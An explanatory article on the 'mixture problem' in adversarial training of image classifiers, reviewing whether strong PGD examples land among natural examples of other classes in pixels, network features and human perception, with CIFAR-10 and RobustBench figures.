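# The mixture problem in adversarial training: when strong adversarial examples resemble natural examples of another class

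## What is adversarial training, and what makes a training example too strong?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, withstand small input changes that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. The trainer makes such changes to the training images and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. Researchers have used the method in some form since 2014, and it is still among the most effective defences. The mixture problem is an objection to applying it at full strength. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) that overly strong changes put the altered images of one class among the unaltered images of another, so the model has to fit conflicting labels and learns a worse classifier.

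An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most experiments on the mixture problem use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, belonging to one of ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Some experiments use SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of digits from house numbers.

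Training adjusts the classifier's millions of parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the prediction on an example misses its label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

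An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which for CIFAR-10 means 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. An adversarial example is a natural example (an unaltered image from the dataset) that an attacker has moved slightly to raise the loss on its correct label, usually far enough to cross the boundary. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, and people mostly don't notice changes of that size. Ordinary networks have no defence against adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, includes one normally trained network for comparison,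 which classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of them under attack.

### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. For a training set of N examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

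Here xᵢ is the i-th natural example, yᵢ is its label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss. δᵢ is the perturbation added to xᵢ, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, in this case all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under those worst perturbations. The min-max idea was a couple of years older, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). Mądry's group added a workable way of solving the inner problem on deep networks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) still uses the same objective, attack and radius.

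That attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an image x with label y, it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by exactly the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value ends up more than ε from its natural value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 100/255, the step size α is 2/255 and the radius ε is 8/255. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value rises to 102/255, 104/255, 106/255 and 108/255, then stays there however many more steps the attack takes. In practice, the attack usually starts from a random point within the radius instead of from the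 natural image.

One step of adversarial training then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of natural examples with their labels.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and run PGD on each image. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and ten steps later became common.
3. Give each perturbed image the label of the natural example it came from. Nobody checks whether that label still fits.
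4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and change the parameters a little to lower it, exactly as in ordinary training.

The next batch meets a slightly different model, so the attack has to start afresh, which makes the method compute-intensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a regular one.

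Updating on the perturbed images lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. This follows from Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, and holds even though the worst perturbation changes when the parameters do. Real networks meet neither condition exactly, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

### Why train on the strongest attack?

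Danskin's theorem gives one reason to train on strong attacks, because it covers only gradients taken at the perturbation that maximizes the loss. The main reason is that if the loss is small under the worst permitted perturbation, it is small under all of them, so no attack within the radius can succeed. Training on a weak attack doesn't guarantee this.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an earlier attack, takes a single step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with larger values of ε, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD seemed to get much closer to the maximum loss. The team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that an attack using only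 gradients was unlikely to find examples with much higher loss, and advised trainers to "use the strongest possible adversary".

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that every image within the radius should keep its original label and that a model can fit all of these images at once.

### What robustness costs, and where it stands

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The choice of attack matters a great deal because a poor one misses adversarial examples that exist. Most researchers now report results on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two automated variants of PGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack,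 which works without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. PGD alone tends to overestimate robust accuracy slightly. Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one percentage point for the 40-step version they used.

Robust accuracy on test images can also fall when adversarial training continues past a certain point, even while the model keeps improving on the adversarial examples it trains on. This is called robust overfitting. It matters for the mixture problem because a change to the training attack might help by delaying this fall rather than by preventing mixing.

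Adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on natural images. In the 2017 experiments, a wide network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The most common explanation is that a fairly simple boundary can separate the training points, but separating the whole box of radius ε around each point requires a boundary that bends much more. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this added complexity as a widely recognised reason why robust models do worse on new images.

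TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). It trains the model on each natural example with its label and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on that example and on an adversarial copy of it. A coefficient sets the weight of the penalty, and therefore how much natural accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness.

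The TRADES paper also gives a toy example in which the conflict is unavoidable. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so an attacker can always cause a mistake. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but perturbations can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, which is the best possible. The example works only because the classes are closer together than the perturbation radius, and whether that is true of real image datasets has to be measured.

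On CIFAR-10 the cost has shrunk over the years but not gone away. These are RobustBench figures at a radius of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES), with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Top entry in 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

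The top entry, the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues, has the best natural accuracy of the robust models in the table. It is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, using the TRADES loss and a conventional strong attack of ten PGD steps of 2/255. Training on a standard ten-step attack is therefore compatible with high natural accuracy, but this doesn't refute the mixture claim, since the extra data and size could be hiding some harm. The same team estimated that robust accuracy would plateau near 90% with further scaling, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their own model.

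Two papers report robust accuracy above 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a modified version of the top model, as the most robust, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because a stronger attack lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4% robust and 91.9% natural accuracy after replacing the top model's final classification layer. The paper uses its own attack procedure, under which the original model scores 74.1%, so the 76.4% is not directly comparable with 73.71%.

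Bunzel measures how much natural accuracy robust models lose. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, natural accuracy averages 87.49%, which is 12.01 points below the best ordinary model and 7.59 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The smaller gap is the fairer measure of this loss, though Bunzel had to compare many of the models with a related design rather than the same one.

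### Three things "strong" can mean

Papers on adversarial training often call an attack strong without saying in what respect, and at least three different settings can make it so.

The most basic factor in an adversarial example's strength is the perturbation radius. Every change that is possible at 8/255 is also possible at 16/255, so the worst-case loss cannot fall as the radius grows. Mądry and colleagues point out that no classifier can do well if an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square.

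An attack can also search more thoroughly within the same radius by taking more steps or larger ones. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single FGSM step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The loss levels off after a small number of steps, so further steps add little, and the image stays within the radius however many steps the attack takes.

The strength of a training example also depends on how far the attack keeps raising the loss after the model has misclassified it. Standard PGD takes all of its steps even if the model is already wrong, and because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the loss can nearly always go higher. With two classes, the prediction flips when the probability of the correct class drops below one half, at a loss of about 0.69. Pushing that probability down to 1% raises the loss to 4.6 but leaves the predicted class the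 same. In their 2020 paper on the mixture problem, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker needs only a confident misclassification, while the training attack maximises the loss "regardless of the model's predictions". Their remedy is an early-stopped attack, which halts at or shortly after the first misclassification.

The radius and this continued push matter most to the mixture problem. The radius limits how far an image can move from its natural position, and the push determines how much of that distance it covers on the wrong side of the boundary. Extra steps matter mainly because they let the push continue longer. An image that starts close to the boundary may cross it on the second of ten steps and spend the other eight moving deeper into the region that the model assigns to another class. However, the current model defines that region, so an image can lie deep inside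 it without being near any natural example of the other class.

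## How can a strong adversarial example end up among natural examples of another class?

Zhang and colleagues introduce the mixture problem with a drawing. Circles and triangles stand for the natural examples of two classes, a black line marks the current decision boundary, and a row of panels shows the attacked versions of both classes over ten steps of PGD. From step 6 to step 10, the attacked circles lie well past the line among the natural triangles, and the attacked triangles lie among the natural circles. They call this "cross-over mixture". They argue that it makes training extremely difficult, because training has to fit the natural examples and their attacked versions at the same time, and that the examples from step 10 can "kill" training.

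In *Friendly Adversarial Training*, the slides for their conference talk, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) attributed the large drop in natural accuracy under adversarial training to the mixture problem. They claimed that strong attacks mix the classes and that this mixing lowers natural accuracy. The drawing can only illustrate this claim, because an illustrator chooses how close together to put the classes. How close they come in a real dataset has to be measured.

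The argument also depends on the model training on natural and attacked examples together. TRADES does this, but standard adversarial training, including the main algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' own paper, uses only attacked examples, so the batch contains no natural triangle that could conflict with a nearby attacked circle. A conflict can still arise because the objective covers every point within the radius of each image, including the image itself. Attacked circles and attacked triangles may land on the same spot, or an update may improve the model's fit at some points while worsening it at others, which the next attack then finds.

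### Resemblance to which natural examples?

The mixture problem concerns strong adversarial examples that resemble natural examples of another class. Every adversarial example also resembles the natural example it came from. A photograph of a cat, attacked at a radius of 8/255, still looks like the same photograph. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) makes this part of the definition, requiring an adversarial example to be so close to its original that both have the same true class. Labelling the attacked photograph "cat" is therefore correct, and it trains the model on an image it had misclassified.

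The mixture problem arises when a strong adversarial example resembles natural examples of a different class. If an attacked photograph of a cat ended up among natural photographs of trucks, its label would conflict with theirs, and a model that learned to classify images like it as cats would start to get trucks wrong.

An attacked cat image could be among natural truck images in several senses. It could look like a truck to people, its pixel values could be close to those of truck photographs, or the network could compute internal values for it much like those it computes for trucks. Zhang and colleagues expect the mixing on real images to appear in the outputs of a network's intermediate layers, and perhaps not in the pixels at all. Misclassification alone does not establish mixing, because the current model may classify the attacked cat as a truck even when there are no trucks nearby.

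### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, with one natural blue example at 0 and one natural orange example at 1. The model answers blue below a threshold and orange above it, and is more confident the further an input is from the threshold. The attack therefore moves the blue example right and the orange example left, in steps of 0.1, until each has moved by the full radius ε.

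With ε = 0.3 and a badly placed threshold at 0.2, the model classifies both natural examples correctly, but a small push is enough to fool it on blue. The attack moves blue to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, where the model classifies it as orange. It also moves orange to 0.7, which the model still classifies correctly. Training the model to classify both moved examples correctly requires a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Cross-entropy treats the two classes symmetrically, so the threshold settles at 0.5, as far as possible from both natural examples. Adversarial training works as it should here, and the attack is useful because it crosses the boundary.

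If ε increases to 0.6 and the model starts with the good threshold at 0.5, six attack steps move the blue example to 0.6 and the orange example to 0.4. The attacked points have swapped order, so a single threshold can fit them only by labeling points below 0.5 orange and points above it blue, which misclassifies both natural examples.

Training would not reverse the model in one go, and a little algebra shows what happens instead. Let the probability of orange at position x be 1/(1 + e^(−w(x − 0.5))), where w sets how sharply the model switches from blue to orange. For any w above zero, the loss on either attacked point is then

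$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,w(\varepsilon-0.5)}\right)$$

With w = 10, the loss is 0.13 at ε = 0.3 and 1.31 at ε = 0.6. At the smaller radius, training can lower the loss further by increasing w, which makes the model more confident. At ε = 0.6, increasing w raises the loss, so training reduces w. At w = 0, the model gives each class a probability of 50% for every input, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Negative values don't help, because the attack then reverses direction too. Training at this radius therefore turns a model that classified both natural examples correctly into one whose output doesn't depend on the input.

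A more flexible model could fit all four points by predicting blue at 0, orange at 0.4, blue at 0.6 and orange at 1. But the attack can move the blue point at 0 anywhere up to 0.6, so next time it could move it to 0.4, where the model now predicts orange.

With ε = 1, the attack can move each example all the way to the other. The attacked blue example lands at 1, on the natural orange one, and the attacked orange example lands at 0, on the natural blue one. If training uses equal numbers of natural and attacked examples, each of these inputs is labeled blue half the time and orange half the time. If the model gives orange probability p at one of them, the average loss there is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which has its minimum of ln 2 at p = ½. A larger model can't get below this loss, because it still gives each input only one set of probabilities.

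### Crossing the boundary is not the fault

The case of ε = 0.3 has a counterpart for neural networks. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines the margin of an example as its distance from the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation that makes the model wrong ends at this boundary. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a suitable training step that lowers the loss at that point also widens the margin.

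The guarantee fails when ε is larger than the margin. The attacked point then lies beyond the boundary, and the model can become less wrong there without moving the boundary outwards. On the line, with the threshold at 0.2 and the attacked blue point at 0.3, a flexible model might lower its loss at 0.3 while the threshold moves back to 0.15. Ding and colleagues draw two outcomes with the same fall in loss, one with a wider margin and one with a narrower margin. This is a separate reason to be wary of very strong training examples, and it applies even when no other class is nearby.

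Zhang and colleagues also accept training examples that cross the decision boundary. They recommend training on examples that the model gets wrong by a small amount, which they say fine-tune the boundary. The number of training examples that cross the boundary therefore doesn't measure mixing.

### When can two classes meet?

On the line, the trouble started at ε = 0.5, half the distance between the two natural examples. For a whole dataset, let d be the class separation, the smallest distance between two natural examples of different classes. Like ε, it is a distance set by whichever pixel value differs most. The two kinds of overlap then begin at different radii:

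- Attacked examples of two classes can meet once 2ε ≥ d, since each has to cover only half the distance.
- An attacked example can reach a natural example of the other class once ε ≥ d, since it has to cover the whole distance alone.

An attacker could make two images from different classes identical by moving both to their pixel-by-pixel average. At a radius of 8/255, this works only if the images differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, which would make them near-duplicates with different labels.

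Adversarial examples can start to do damage at half the radius needed to place them among natural examples of another class, which is where the drawing that introduced the mixture problem shows them. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. In their terms, two examples of different classes conflict if an attacker could move both to the same point. Let q₁ be the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct class anywhere the attacker can move the first example, and q₂ the same for the second. In a two-class problem, the probabilities of the two classes at the shared point add up to 1. Neither q₁ nor q₂ can be higher than the corresponding probability there, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, and the average worst-case loss on the pair is at least ln 2. For examples a distance of 1 apart, this bound already holds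 at ε = 0.5, whereas moving one example onto the other takes ε = 1.

The limit applies only to conflicting examples. The loss on the others can still be close to zero, so a few overlapping pairs in a dataset of 50,000 images would barely raise the average loss.

With more than two classes, three or more examples can conflict at a single point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) analyzes how this affects the number of mistakes, and similar reasoning holds for cross-entropy. If an attacker can move three examples of different classes to the same point, the probabilities a model gives their correct classes there can total at most 1, so the lowest possible average loss on the three rises to ln 3, about 1.10. When the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, any three examples that conflict in pairs can also be moved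 to one common point, so this higher minimum always applies to them.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves that if the classes are more than 2ε apart, there is a classifier that is right on every natural example and every permitted perturbation of it. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest natural example. An attacked image is at most ε from its original and more than ε from every natural example of another class, so the nearest natural example always has the right label. The proof doesn't establish whether training will find such a classifier. The CIFAR-10 training images meet the condition at the usual radius of 0.031, since Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.212 between images of different classes.

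Both overlap conditions concern pixels and hold for every model, so an overlap in pixels is a permanent conflict in the training problem. Two images that are far apart in pixels may still produce similar outputs in an intermediate layer. This kind of overlap makes the problem harder for the current model, but it may be temporary, because the outputs depend on the current parameters and further training may separate them.

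### Where the idea came from

In 2018, before the mixture claim appeared, Cai and colleagues objected that standard adversarial training uses a strong attack from the beginning and "seems to overfit to the attack in use". They proposed a curriculum that starts with natural examples and adds a PGD step whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs (passes through the training set).

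The evidence for this was mixed. On its own, the curriculum saved training time but didn't make models more robust. Cai and colleagues reported large gains only after they also mixed weaker attacks into each batch and rounded pixel values to 4 bits. In a later comparison, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the method had 46.06% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, hardly more than the 45.80% of standard adversarial training. Its natural accuracy was lower, at 77.43% compared with 87.30%.

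This early objection also had little to do with mixing. In the version of PGD that Cai and colleagues used, each step has size ε/k, where k is the number of steps, so an attack with one step can move an image as far as an attack with seven. The one-step attack is weaker only because it is worse at finding the direction that raises the loss most.

Increasing the radius gradually is closer to the remedy that follows from the mixture claim, since it limits how far the images move early in training. When Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at a radius of 24/255 from the start, its natural accuracy was 10.90%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When they increased the radius from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, natural accuracy was 58.36%. The first run seems to have failed because the attack was too strong too early. An unavoidable conflict between images can't explain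 why only that run collapsed, because both runs ended at the same radius. Twice 24/255 is 0.188, which is also below the measured class separation.

The overlap argument appeared four months before the paper that named it. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) called the demands of adversarial training "infeasible" at common radii because the regions around images of different classes overlap. They give the example of a bird from the CIFAR-10 training set with images of deer within 8/255 of it. A model that classifies every image in that region as a bird will misclassify those deer if they appear at test time. However, these deer are not in the training set, and Yang and colleagues' measurements rule out such close pairs within the training set and between training and test images.

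Balaji and colleagues proposed a separate radius for each image. Their procedure shrinks the radius when the attack changes the model's prediction and enlarges it when the attack fails. But a changed prediction shows only that the image is close to the model's current boundary, not that the attacked image has become a deer or is close to one.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) later combined this diagnosis with the name "cross-over mixture" in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*. They argue that when all images are perturbed within the same radius, those near the boundary end up "in the area of natural examples". Their evidence is that as the training radius grows, natural accuracy keeps falling while robust accuracy rises by less and less. Mixing could produce that pattern, but so could attacks that overshoot the boundary with another class without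 landing among its natural examples.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added the name and the emphasis on how long the attack continues after the model is already wrong. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner were also looking for gentler training examples at the time. Their paper *SAT* (2020) presents a method that moves from easier to harder adversarial examples, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as independent support for their own approach.

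The 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues changed the explanation. They write that strong adversarial examples cross the boundary and "are close to natural data", but leave out that these natural data belong to another class. They then cite the curriculum paper for the consequence, which is that the model overfits to adversarial examples because standard training uses only those. The original argument was nearly the reverse, since it assumed that the model trains on both natural and adversarial examples and concluded that it can't fit both.

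If the data conflict, the loss on the adversarial training examples should stay high however long training continues, whereas an overfitted model should do well on those examples and badly on new images. The survey's description looks more like robust overfitting at the usual radius, though conflicts could still occur for a minority of images or at larger radii. More training images should reduce overfitting but cannot resolve a conflict between two labels for the same input.

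## Does the mixing really happen, and where?

At the usual radius, attacked CIFAR-10 training images of different classes do not overlap in pixel space. They do mix in the last layers of a network that is not yet robust, but this mixing can disappear as adversarial training continues. A small share of attacked images also look like another class to people, which seems to happen mostly when the attacked model is already fairly robust.

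### In the pixels

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image with a different label. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in a few broad categories). The last column below is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the smallest radius at which attacked versions of two such images could meet.

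| Dataset | Usual radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Attacked training images can meet at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. The two copies do conflict, but no attack caused the conflict. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

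On CIFAR-10, attacked images of two classes cannot meet below ε = 0.106 (27/255), more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. An attacked image would need a radius of 0.212 to reach a natural image of another class. The drawing that introduced the mixture problem therefore cannot describe CIFAR-10 pixels at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues did run some experiments at radii large enough for attacked images to meet, going up to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on SVHN.

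CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, comes much closer to mixing. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a separation of 0.067 in the CIFAR-100 training set. Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so the closest pair differs by 17/255. Attacking both images at 8/255 can close 16/255 of that gap, which leaves them one brightness level apart. Most of the dataset is much farther apart, with an average separation of 0.371 in the same measurements.

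These figures hold only for the images in the datasets. Adding images can shrink the smallest distance but never increase it, so we can infer little from the CIFAR-10 figure about a model trained on 300 million synthetic images, such as the top model on RobustBench.

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof gives each input the class of the nearest natural example. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are much farther apart than this classifier needs. After a perturbation of 0.031, a training image is still more than five times as far from any image of another class as from its original. The distances that the classifier compares change slowly as the input changes, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks should learn functions with this property. As a proof of concept, they built networks that are accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

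The theorem assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could occur, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the test images are also far from training images of other classes. But test images are far from training images of their own class too, which weakens the reply. When Park and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 test image the label of the nearest training image in pixel distance, they got 81.77% of them wrong, where guessing would get 90% wrong. (Their table heads this column "accuracy", but they treat it as an error rate in the text, and the figure of 95.47% for CIFAR-100 makes sense only as one.) Most natural test images are thus closest to an image of another class even before an attack, so it doesn't mean much for an adversarial example to be "among the natural examples of another class" in pixel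 distance.

We can test for conflict more directly by checking whether a network can fit the attacked training images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of the training images correctly under ten-step PGD, compared with 43.51% of the test images. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of network for 400 epochs with the usual ten-step attack at 8/255. Both reached perfect accuracy on the training images, natural and attacked. A network can therefore fit full-strength adversarial examples of the CIFAR-10 training images at this radius, and the errors occur on new images, as they would with overfitting.

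### Inside the network

Zhang and colleagues looked for mixing between two CIFAR-10 classes, bird and deer, in an eight-layer network trained on natural images. They attacked the images with 20 steps of PGD, each of size 0.007, within a radius of 0.031. For each image they recorded the output of layer 7, the last layer before the class scores, and reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the outputs vary most. In the plots, the natural birds and deer form separate groups, while the attacked ones are heavily mixed. With the early-stopped attack, set here to halt as soon as the network misclassifies the image, the two classes stay mostly apart.

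The appendix repeats the exercise for layers 6 and 8, and with t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It also plots deer, horses and trucks at layers 38, 40 and 41 of a much larger network, a 41-layer Wide ResNet trained on all ten classes. These plots show the same pattern.

The plots suggest that the mixing happens but don't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues judged the mixing by eye and gave no numerical measure of it. Points that overlap in two dimensions may also be far apart in the full space. The claim is that attacked birds mix with natural deer, but natural and attacked images appear in separate panels, so the plots directly show only attacked birds mixing with attacked deer.

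The choice of model is a bigger problem. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the layer-7 outputs, so the boundary between bird and deer is flat in that space, and any attack that changes the prediction has to move the output across it. Attacks succeed on nearly every image when a network is trained only on natural images, so the full attack was bound to put most birds on the deer side and most deer on the bird side. The early-stopped attack was bound to leave them near the boundary because it stops there. Much of the contrast between the plots therefore follows from how the two attacks work.

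Su and colleagues put numbers on this. When natural training continues long enough, the outputs of the second-to-last layer for all training images of a class shrink towards a single point, and the average outputs of the classes spread out as evenly as possible. Researchers call this neural collapse. With C classes, the angle θ between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, satisfies

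$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes, θ is about 96 degrees. Su and colleagues attacked the training images of such networks at 8/255, which made the networks misclassify all of them. They grouped the attacked images by predicted class. Each group's average pointed in almost the same direction as the average of that class's natural images. They call this "cluster leaping".

The attack only pushes an image away from its correct class, so it could have left the image in the empty space between the groups. Random noise of about the same size hardly moved the outputs. For naturally trained networks, then, the mixture claim holds in the last layers, and more literally than Zhang and colleagues' plots could show. The mixing is imperfect, since the attacked images are more scattered than the natural ones.

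The mixing increases with depth. In the early layers of the same networks, attacked images are grouped about as tightly as natural ones. When Su and colleagues classified images by the nearest class average in an early layer, they got around 40% of the attacked images right, while the full network got none right.

In the networks that Su and colleagues adversarially trained to perfect accuracy, the attacked images of each class end up clustered around the same point as the natural images of that class, but less tightly. During training, the angle between the natural and attacked class averages grows and then shrinks. Su and colleagues explain that the network has to form distinct classes before an attack can push images from one to another. They measured class averages, not individual images, but the result is consistent with mixing that appears partway through training and then goes away.

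This evidence has limits. Few people would train for 400 epochs in practice, because of robust overfitting. The tight grouping did not carry over to test images, where it was weaker after adversarial training than after natural training. Networks trained with TRADES also fitted the training data but never formed such tight groups, so a network can be robust without them.

Park and colleagues come closest to counting how often mixing happens in test images. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. For each test image, they found the natural training image with the most similar output in the second-to-last layer and checked whether it belonged to the test image's true class. In TRADES, β is the weight of the robustness penalty.

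| Training method | Natural test images: nearest training image has the right class | Attacked test images: nearest training image has the right class | Network's accuracy on attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural training | 92.65% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD training | 81.80% | 47.82% | 49.18% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 86.93% | 43.55% | 46.29% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 81.15% | 49.26% | 51.23% |

After PGD training, 18% of natural test images are closest to a natural training image of another class. Attacking the test images raises this to 52%, so mixing is common even in fairly robust networks.

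Although the last two columns are very similar, a wrong prediction is an unreliable guide to where an attacked image has landed, especially in a robust network. For the naturally trained network, the nearest training image had the predicted class for 99.99% of attacked images, so the neighbour test is nearly the same as counting wrong predictions. After PGD training, the two classes matched for only 67.95%. Using the majority class among the 100 nearest training images raises this to 83.04%, but that class still differs from the prediction for about a sixth of attacked images.

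Park and colleagues argue that this overlap causes the errors. The table can't establish that, because a network that generalises poorly for any other reason would also have both the overlap and the errors. Their training method provides better evidence. It generates attacked images that move as far as possible from their own class and towards other classes in the second-to-last layer, then trains the network to bring them back to the natural images of their own class. On CIFAR-10 this gave 91.01% natural accuracy and 52.05% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77% and 38.15% for their PGD-trained network. The method also differs from PGD training in other ways, including extra randomly altered copies of each image, so less overlap may not fully explain the gain. But the result still counts against the idea that mixed examples ruin training, because the attack is designed to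 maximise mixing and the network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one on both natural and attacked images.

### In what people see

The third place to look for mixing is the images themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best model and kept the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the model got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, at their own pace. GPT-4 did the same task. The three people then labelled the natural versions.

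The attack lowered the three people's accuracy by an average of 25% compared with the natural versions of the images, and by at least 21% for each person. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the attacked images right.

Bartoldson and colleagues then classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. They required high confidence from a single labeller because people sometimes guess right without seeing the object. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

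They describe two kinds of invalid image. Some are ambiguous and show no clear object of any class. The others, 39% of the total, are "deceptive", meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In these, the attack seems to have added features of a bird, deer or dog to the natural image. For example, one horse turned into what looks like a dog.

Only the deceptive images fit the mixture claim, since an ambiguous image doesn't resemble another class. About 284 images are deceptive, which is 11% of the images that fooled the model and just under 3% of the test set.

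The study's best-known number is an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, but people labeled only the other 2,629, with an average accuracy of about 64%. Excluding the invalid images raises the human estimate to 96.46% and the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that the attack targeted the model, so these figures don't measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them.

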